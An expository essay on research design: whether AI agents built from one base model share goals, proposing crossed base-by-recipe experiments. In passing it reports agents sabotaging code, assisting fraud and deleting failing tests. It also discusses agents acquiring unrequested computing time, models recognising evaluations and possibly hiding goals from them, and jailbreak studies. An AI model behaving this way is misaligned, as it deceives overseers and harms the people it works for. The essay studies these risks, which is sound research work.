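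Models post-trained from the same base can also diverge in one respect and stay similar in another. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems a base model gets better at during post-training, and found that separate runs from the same base tended to improve on the same problems. For one base, the gains of two post-trained versions correlated at 0.37, while the best predictions from the base model alone reached 0.28. For a second base, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. These correlations are modest, but they show that different training can push models from the same base in a common direction. The existence proof is compatible with goals behaving like the patterns of giving way, which each training recipe seems to set anew, or like the gains in problem-solving, which the runs partly share.

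### Are surveys the best evidence available?

Researchers have to work with the evidence they have, and surveys are cheap, repeatable and easy to run on many sibling models. These are good reasons to run surveys, but they don't change the likelihood ratio. If the best available evidence has a ratio of 1.125, a 50% belief should still fall only to 47%, and we should remain unsure.

Self-reports predict behaviour poorly in people too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) explains that psychologists also collect ratings from observers and records of what people do in structured situations. A leading model may recognise a questionnaire as a test and adjust its answers, which is another reason to prefer records of behaviour, although models can also recognise behavioural tests.

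Researchers can collect such records from agents now. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. With evidence like this, we don't have to infer behaviour from self-description, which is the weakest of the steps measured so far. On the figures above, observed chat behaviour would correlate with an agent's goal at 0.5, about eleven times as strongly as a questionnaire score would, and the agent's own behaviour should correlate more strongly still. The case studies were not designed to compare sibling models, so surveys may remain the only evidence for many pairs. Surveys are then most useful for choosing which pairs to study as agents.

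### Does the criticism prove too much?

If chat answers reveal so little about future agents, perhaps nothing about today's models reveals much. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* comes close to this view. It argues that studies of present models and the older, more pessimistic theories of AI risk conflict less than they seem to, because the two are about different things.

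Others in that debate thought this went too far. One replied that carefully designed experiments on today's AIs could yield significant data, even if watching ChatGPT does not. Another addressed a related question, whether AI can greatly speed up science without dangerously pursuing goals. They estimated that today's language models favor the view that it can by a likelihood ratio of about 1.5:1 or 2:1, which would move a 50% belief to 60% or 67%. The same person argued that these updates should grow as AI systems come to resemble the ones people worry about, and asked those who had not begun updating when they planned to start. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who dismisses survey evidence. If they think its likelihood ratio is small, they should be able to say what it is and describe evidence that would have a larger one.

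Even firm pessimists treat some present results as weak evidence about future AI. In one well-known experiment, training language models to write flawed code also led them to declare themselves Nazis. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but a page on the book's website, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, takes this result as mildly good news, because good behaviour might spread in the same way. It calls the result a minor update.

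Doubting surveys does not require rejecting all other evidence. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that researchers tie each claim to the level at which they collected the evidence, and report the configuration they tested. A refusal test is good evidence about refusals in chat under the system prompt tested. An agent's record of deleting failing tests is good evidence about that agent in that scaffold, and somewhat weaker evidence about the same model in another scaffold. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for claims about conditions less like those tested, but the agent's record bears much more directly on the question about goals.

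### Similar answers are no better

The same doubts apply when siblings agree. If questionnaire scores correlate with the strength of a goal at 0.045, two siblings with identical scores would typically differ in that strength 99.9% as much as two chosen at random. Two siblings whose scores lie two standard deviations apart would differ in it by only 0.09 standard deviations on average. Neither agreement nor disagreement is therefore strong evidence about whether the successors will have the same goals. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that no finite set of behavioural tests can identify a model's underlying alignment, since models could pass all the same tests and differ somewhere outside them.

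Agreement also has an obvious explanation that has nothing to do with goals. A company is unlikely to release a model that seems hostile, so released models will mostly seem nice whatever they want. Suppose that two siblings both endorse honesty with probability 0.95 if their successors will share goals and 0.93 if they will not. Seeing both endorse it would raise a 50% belief in shared goals to 50.5%. (The match in the earlier table did more because those figures made a match unusual.)

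Discrediting a measurement doesn't support the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. For example, if a wall looks red and you then learn that it is lit by a red lamp, you lose your reason to think that the wall is red, but you don't gain a reason to think that it is white.

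Contreras's results are an undercutting defeater of this kind, because they weaken the survey evidence without supporting the opposite conclusion. Someone who had trusted surveys, and whose belief in shared goals had fallen from 50% to 12.5%, should return to about 47%, not rise to 80%, on deciding that the loose figures were right. Their final belief depends almost entirely on what they believed before the survey, and therefore on arguments about when goals form and how much training the siblings share.

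A measurement can also be reliably backwards, like the stated intentions to avoid stereotypes in Kocielnik and colleagues' study. If the sibling models whose answers differed most had the most similar goals, survey differences would be evidence of shared goals, but nobody has found such a pattern. A plainer rebuttal to the idea that survey differences suggest different goals would be two siblings that disagree on a questionnaire but, when running as agents, keep working towards the same outcome despite obstacles.

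## What would show that a shared base model produces shared goals, or does not?

If Tülu 3 and Hermes 3, running as agents, both kept working towards the same outcome despite obstacles, they would share a goal, but not necessarily because they share a base model. Both post-training recipes might have rewarded that outcome, or capable agents in general might pursue it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to apply the same recipes to other base models and see whether the goal appears there too.

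### Every base with every recipe

In a crossed design, researchers would fine-tune every base model with every recipe. With four base models and four recipes, they would train each of the 16 pairings several times, using different random seeds. Itzhak and colleagues did something similar when they swapped fine-tuning data between two base models, but they measured cognitive biases. No one seems to have run such an experiment on the goals of agents.

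The experiment needs new seeds because two runs of the same recipe can differ a good deal by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this step to measuring one object twice to check a ruler's precision before claiming that two objects differ in length. In that project, the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

Researchers should also choose the recipes carefully, because each one combines data, methods and formatting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of Llama siblings could not separate these. An effect would be easier to trace if two of the recipes had the same imitation data and differed only in their reinforcement-learning tasks. At least one recipe should include long reinforcement learning with tools, since future agents may get their goals from that kind of training. Because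 some base models learn faster than others, researchers should decide in advance whether "the same recipe" means the same number of training steps or training until the models are equally skilled.

Each agent then gets a score for how strongly it pursues some outcome:

score = mean + base + recipe + base-by-recipe + seed + error

This is the same sum as for the traits of chat models, except that the base and recipe terms are now distances above or below the mean. The base-by-recipe term is the interaction between the two, the seed term is chance variation in training, and the error term comes from testing each model a limited number of times.

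An invented example has 4 bases, 4 recipes and 3 seeds for each combination, which makes 48 models. The researchers test each model enough to make measurement error negligible. The table gives the other variances, in arbitrary units, and shows which terms each kind of pair shares.

| Term | Variance | Siblings with different recipes | Same recipe, different bases | Same base and recipe, different seeds |
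|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.04 | Shared | | Shared |
| Recipe | 0.10 | | Shared | Shared |
| Base-by-recipe | 0.04 | | | Shared |
| Seed | 0.02 | | | |
| Total, and correlation of the pair | 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90 |

The correlation between two models' scores is the variance of the terms they share divided by the total variance. If one model scores 10 points above average, the best guess is that a model with the same base but a different recipe scores 2 points above average, and one with the same recipe but a different base scores 5 points above. Sharing a base would then make models' goals slightly more alike, but less so than sharing a recipe would.

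The closest existing experiment measured refusals instead of goals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets, differing only in their pretraining seed. They gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training with two different seeds, then tested the resulting 150 models on prompts meant to get around refusals. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models refused, the pretraining seed for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

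Which prompts a model refused depended much more on the pretraining run than on the dataset. Two models from the same base refused almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the bases had the same data but different seeds, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when they had different data. The team also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on other hardware, and the result was barely closer to the original model than a model trained with a new seed. A "shared base" therefore has to mean one particular trained network, because pretraining again on the same text produces a new base.

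The siblings behind the 0.984 figure shared a recipe as well as a base, so their similarity can't be attributed to the base alone. They correspond to the pair in the invented example that correlates at 0.90, not the pair at 0.20. Huang and Cai compared siblings with different recipes and found that they gave way to users on largely different questions. To learn how much of the similarity would remain after a change of recipe, researchers have to vary both the base and the recipe in one experiment.

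### Two ways to misread the variances

A goal common to every model produces no variance. If all 48 agents spent a fifth of their budget on computing time that their tasks did not require, the base, recipe and seed terms would all be zero. Someone who looked only at the variances might conclude that the models had no goal in common.

So researchers also have to compare the average with what an indifferent agent would do. They could offer the agents something useless at the same price as computing time. If the agents spend 20% of their budget on computing time and 2% on the useless item, they probably want the computing time.

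Much of the similarity between two models can be common to all models. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, even models with different datasets refused many of the same prompts, partly because nearly all models refused the plainest harmful requests and gave in to the strongest attacks. For one group of prompts, they could estimate these common effects and subtract them. The difference in correlation between pairs from one base and pairs from different runs on the same data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Subtracting these effects is the right way to measure what a base adds, but anyone asking whether two agents would pursue the same thing has to include them.

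An experiment with 48 models is also small if the models come from only four bases. It has three degrees of freedom, or independent comparisons between bases, because researchers measure each base against the average of all four, and any three of the differences determine the fourth. Training more models from the same four bases does not change this.

In the example, the expected variance between the four bases' average scores is

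0.04 + 0.04/4 + 0.02/12 ≈ 0.052

because each average covers four recipes and 12 models. Subtracting the last two terms, about 0.012, recovers the base variance. But if the effects follow bell curves, the variance that researchers actually observe between four averages will lie anywhere from 0.004 to 0.161 in 95% of experiments. Their estimate of the base variance, whose true value is 0.04, could then be anything from zero to about 0.15. A standard significance test would detect the base effect only about half the time.

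Twelve bases with four recipes and one seed also make 48 models, and would detect the effect about 84% of the time. This design could not separate a base-by-recipe effect from random variation, so researchers would have to repeat at least some pairings. Even big experiments leave a lot of uncertainty. With 25 datasets, the interval around Chang and colleagues' figure of 49% ran from 12% to 70%. Gringras used only six models and four safety tests, and estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

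Pretraining many base models is expensive. Chang and colleagues could use 75 because their main models had only about a billion parameters each. Models that small are unlikely to keep pursuing a goal when they meet obstacles, and the models that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied did not do this consistently either. A cheaper way to get more base models is to branch one pretraining run near its end. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which branches that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text differed in their refusals after identical post-training. But comparing branches would probably understate how much independently pretrained models differ.

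### What counts as pursuing a goal?

The score has to measure more than a preference. Suppose an agent assigned to clean up a customer database can reserve extra computing time, though nobody has mentioned this. Reserving some when it is free and takes one click would be weak evidence of a goal. The evidence would be stronger if the agent paid for the time, found another way to get it when the obvious one failed, and did the same in other scaffolds and on unfamiliar jobs.

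*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) tested whether agents would pay to read about topics the model had said it liked. The agents moved between four virtual rooms of letters. One room had letters on those topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The agents first explored freely. Then the preferred letters cost more to read, and reading the disliked ones earned a reward. The agents' choices generally matched the models' stated preferences, though more closely for some models and conditions than for others. All the models came from Anthropic, and the costs were hypothetical.

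Giving something up is evidence of a preference only if the agent cares about what it gives up. In the database job, each purchase of computing time could use up steps that the agent needs to finish its work. The researchers would first check that agents do not waste steps in other ways. Then they could increase the number of steps each purchase uses. An agent that buys when a purchase uses 1% of its step budget, but stops at 2%, has at most a mild preference.

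The next test is to block the obvious route, for example by making the request form fail. But an agent that gives up may lack the skill rather than the goal. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five leading models on a grid puzzle with a simple objective and found a clear gap between their performance in ideal conditions and in realistic ones, such as changing surroundings and unreliable information.

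To allow for skill, researchers could test each agent again with explicit instructions to obtain the computing time. The score could then be

goal score = (A − C) / (B − C)

where A is how often the agent gets round the obstacle when nobody mentions the outcome, B is how often it does so when told to, and C is how often it goes to the same trouble for something useless. If these are 45%, 80% and 10%, the score is 35/70, or 0.5. If B is hardly above C, the agent could not have got round the obstacle even if it had wanted to, and the score means nothing.

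Agents with the same goal can also act differently because they have different beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate the two. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From these answers they calculated which relative costs of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain the decisions. Leaving deferral aside, and writing p for the probability of disease, a model should diagnose it when

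p × (cost of a missed illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, a model should diagnose the illness whenever its estimated probability is above 1/6. Two models that weigh the two errors this way will still give different diagnoses for the same patient if one estimates the probability of illness at 0.25 and the other at 0.10.

The fitted costs matched 61–82% of the models' decisions, while the models' self-reported costs matched 24–60%. This comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. The fitted costs also did not cleanly separate a model's aims from its beliefs, since telling a model the true probability changed the costs that its decisions implied.

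Testing whether a goal carries over to unfamiliar settings means predicting what an agent will do in them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* predicted agents' actions from one game to another, taking into account both what each agent valued and how well it planned. Planning matters because an agent that contributes little to a shared fund may be selfish, or may just be thinking one round ahead. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the agent perfectly followed the priorities in its instructions.

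Those priorities came from prompts, so the result is not evidence of goals that training produced. But the method would work equally well without the prompts. If an agent's purchases in the database job predict what it buys when it schedules deliveries in a different scaffold, its choices reflect more than a habit tied to one setting.

### Whose success does the agent want?

Siblings that both seek computing time may want the same work done, or each may want the time for itself. One way to find out is to let an agent give up a machine to a sibling. Suppose the agent gives weight w to its partner's work and 1 − w to its own. Losing c pages of its own work so that the partner can do g more is worthwhile to it if

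w × g > (1 − w) × c, which means w > c / (c + g)

An agent that cares only about the total has a w of 0.5, so it gives whenever the partner would gain more than it would lose. One that cares only about its own success has a w of 0 and never gives. An agent that sacrifices 3,000 pages so that its partner can do 5,000 must have a w above 0.375. Researchers can vary the two amounts to find the point at which an agent stops giving.

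| What the agent wants | A sibling would gain more than the agent loses | An unrelated agent would gain more than the agent loses | A sibling would gain less than the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much work done as possible, by anyone | Gives | Gives | Keeps |
| Its own success | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Its siblings' success as much as its own | Gives | Keeps | Keeps |
| To be accommodating | Gives | Gives | Gives |

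Without the final column, a model that post-training had made agreeable would look like one that shared its sibling's goal. The researchers also have to vary what the agent knows about its partner, because it can favour its siblings only if it can recognise them or is told which models they are.

Existing results suggest that models tend to act in their own interest. In the games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, three models with no assigned priorities gave almost no weight to their partner's payoff. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied pairs of agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. Compared with people, the agents gave less weight to their partner's preferences and were more likely to compromise when doing so raised their own reward. So agents running on the same model do not automatically treat each other's success as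 their own.

However, a game that assigns each player a payoff encourages selfish play. *Jointly Modeling* instructed agents to value only the other player's payoff, and the estimated weight on that payoff rose to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one instruction can remove an agent's self-interest, that self-interest looks more like an interpretation of the rules than a goal. A test of models that share a base model should therefore give each agent a task but no score of its own to maximise.

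### Can the test find a goal that is there?

If the experiment found no shared goals, the test might have been too insensitive to detect them. Researchers can check this by including models with a known trained-in goal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this approach for changes in chat behaviour. Kaplan compared two samples from one unchanged model to see how large a difference noise alone could produce. Kaplan then trained models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all, to find the smallest share the test could detect. When the test found no change, Kaplan calculated how large a change it could have missed.

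One of the two models, a small Qwen model that reasons before it answers, gave normal-looking answers even when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. Measurements of its internal activity, however, shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. Researchers should therefore run any test of agents' goals both with and without reasoning.

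For goals, the doses would be different amounts of training to seek computing time. Researchers could also usefully plant the goal in one base model before any post-training, much as Baines and colleagues did with the dispatchers' charter. A sound analysis should attribute the planted goal to that base. If the goal disappears under every post-training recipe, that would show that models that share a base do not necessarily inherit a goal the base had.

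Planted goals may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking or on risky financial advice. AI investigators worked out the general subject of the training for 91% of the models when they could see how a model's internal activity differed from the original's, and for 39% when they could only question the model, up to 50 times.

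But the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as narrow text, and ordinary chat training left hardly any. So experimenters should mix plenty of ordinary training data with the data that plants the goals. A test that finds only goals planted without ordinary data might miss a goal that emerged by itself.

### What each result would favour

Before running the experiment, researchers should write down how probable each result is under each hypothesis, so that the results can't influence the likelihood ratios. Chang and colleagues stated in advance their predictions and how they would interpret them.

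| Result | What it would favour | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings pursue the same outcomes under every recipe, and models from other bases pursue different ones | A base effect: a shared base produces shared goals | Whether the models from one base also recognise tests in the same way |
| Models with one recipe pursue the same outcomes whatever their base, and siblings with different recipes are no more alike than unrelated models | A recipe effect | Which part of the recipe is responsible |
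| Nearly all models pursue one outcome much more than an indifferent agent would, and stronger models do so more | Convergence among capable agents | Whether they have common training text, a common teacher or a common scaffold |
| Siblings agree under some recipes and not under others | A base effect that depends on the training | Which recipes resemble those of future agents |
| Repeats of one pairing differ as much as unrelated models do | Goals that depend on luck | Whether longer training makes the repeats agree |
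| The test misses planted goals, agents cannot get round obstacles even when told to, or the estimated base effect could be either zero or large | Nothing | How to improve the test or add more bases |

The effect of a shared base model could differ from goal to goal. Nearly all agents might seek computing time, while only those trained with a certain recipe go out of their way to report accurately. Each candidate goal needs its own analysis, because averaging the two scores would hide this difference. The results of the giving test are also needed to interpret a large base effect, because agents built on the same base model could each want machines for themselves and so be rivals.

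### Other explanations for the same results

Different developers train their base models on much of the same web text. A goal that all the models learned from that text would look like one that capable agents converge on. One remedy is to include a base model whose developers removed the relevant text from its training data, as Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI. If agents built on that model are equally capable but lack the goal, the goal probably came from the text rather than from capability.

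A common teacher model could have a similar effect, as it did among the students in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Base models can also carry a teacher's influence. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that earlier Qwen chat models helped to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and wrote some of it. An apparent effect of the Qwen2.5 base could therefore come partly from the post-training of those chat models. Researchers should choose bases with well-documented data, and could have two teachers each write a separate version of each recipe's data.

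If all the agents run in one scaffold, its instructions may give them a common aim. The scaffold may also suit some models better than others. Gringras attributed only 0.5% of the variance in safety results to the scaffold, compared with 15.1% to the choice of test, but this small average included large shifts in opposite directions. Every model should therefore run in at least two scaffolds, and the analysis needs a term for how each model responds to each scaffold.

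The hardest problem may be that models can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. The chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six models it examined.

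A model that can recognise a test might not do so unprompted or change its behaviour as a result. In Kaplan's experiments, there was as much change on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. But if agents did hide a goal during tests, they would all look alike, and if only the models from one base hid it, the base would appear to have an effect.

Li and colleagues found a related problem using a small crossed design, in which six models each judged how much transcripts of real work by all six looked like real use. The model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judgements, although it should have made no difference. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. In an experiment on goals, researchers could ask each model to judge its own runs afterwards, then check whether the effect of the base model persists in environments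 that models rarely identify as tests.

### What could measurements inside the network add?

Internal measurements might reveal a goal that doesn't show in a model's behaviour, as they revealed the hidden change in Kaplan's Qwen model. They might also show that a base model contributes something that no test of its behaviour would find. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* compared base models with their post-trained versions on misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. Four of the five base models changed their answers to follow such cues only 0.2–4% as often as the post-trained versions did. But the base models already contained a weak form of the internal direction that drives this behaviour. Post-training made that direction three to five times stronger and made it reliably affect answers. A goal could develop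 in the same way, from a trace that every model built on the same base inherits.

Models with the same base are also easier to compare internally, because they began with identical parameters. Researchers could find a pattern of activity that accompanies the pursuit of computing time in one model, add it to another with the same base, and see whether the second starts to pursue computing time too. The pattern would usually be meaningless in a model with a different base, because separately pretrained networks arrange their internal activity differently. A method that works only between models with the same base will tend to make them look unusually alike, so it cannot replace comparing behaviour across bases.

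An internal pattern is not necessarily a goal. The patterns that Sen Sharma and colleagues found corresponded to tasks in the prompt. To link a pattern to a lasting goal, researchers would have to suppress the pattern and show that the agent stops looking for ways around obstacles on its own but still can when told to.

### Could a trend support claims about stronger agents?

Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models and see whether the base effect grows or shrinks. Christian and colleagues have already compared models of different sizes, using Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of up to 27 billion. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama model favoured "Freedom" over "Love" more than the Gemma model did in all 21 pairs, and with one exception the gap widened as the models got larger. So differences between model families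 do not necessarily fade with size. But these were one-word answers, and the models had also been through Meta's or Google's own post-training.

Extrapolating such a trend is risky. Suppose the base accounts for 40%, 30% and 20% of the variance in three successive generations. After two more generations, that share would be zero if it kept falling by ten points each time, but about 10% if it kept falling by about 30% of its previous value. The first three figures fit both patterns well, and with only a few bases per generation, the error in each figure would be much larger than the difference between the forecasts.

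New generations also differ from their predecessors in several ways at once, because they are larger, undergo longer reinforcement learning, learn from their predecessors' output and recognise tests more easily. An experiment that kept the bases and recipes fixed and varied a single factor would be more informative. For example, it could give each combination of base and recipe 1, 10 and 100 units of reinforcement learning. If models that share a base but have different recipes steadily lose their common goals as this training increases, that is a specific reason to expect the same of agents that undergo even more.

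A forecast would also deserve more trust if earlier ones had been accurate. Researchers could use two generations of models to predict the base model's effect in the third, and publish the prediction before testing it. Even after many accurate forecasts, the next might be wrong about an agent that could reliably tell a test from real work.
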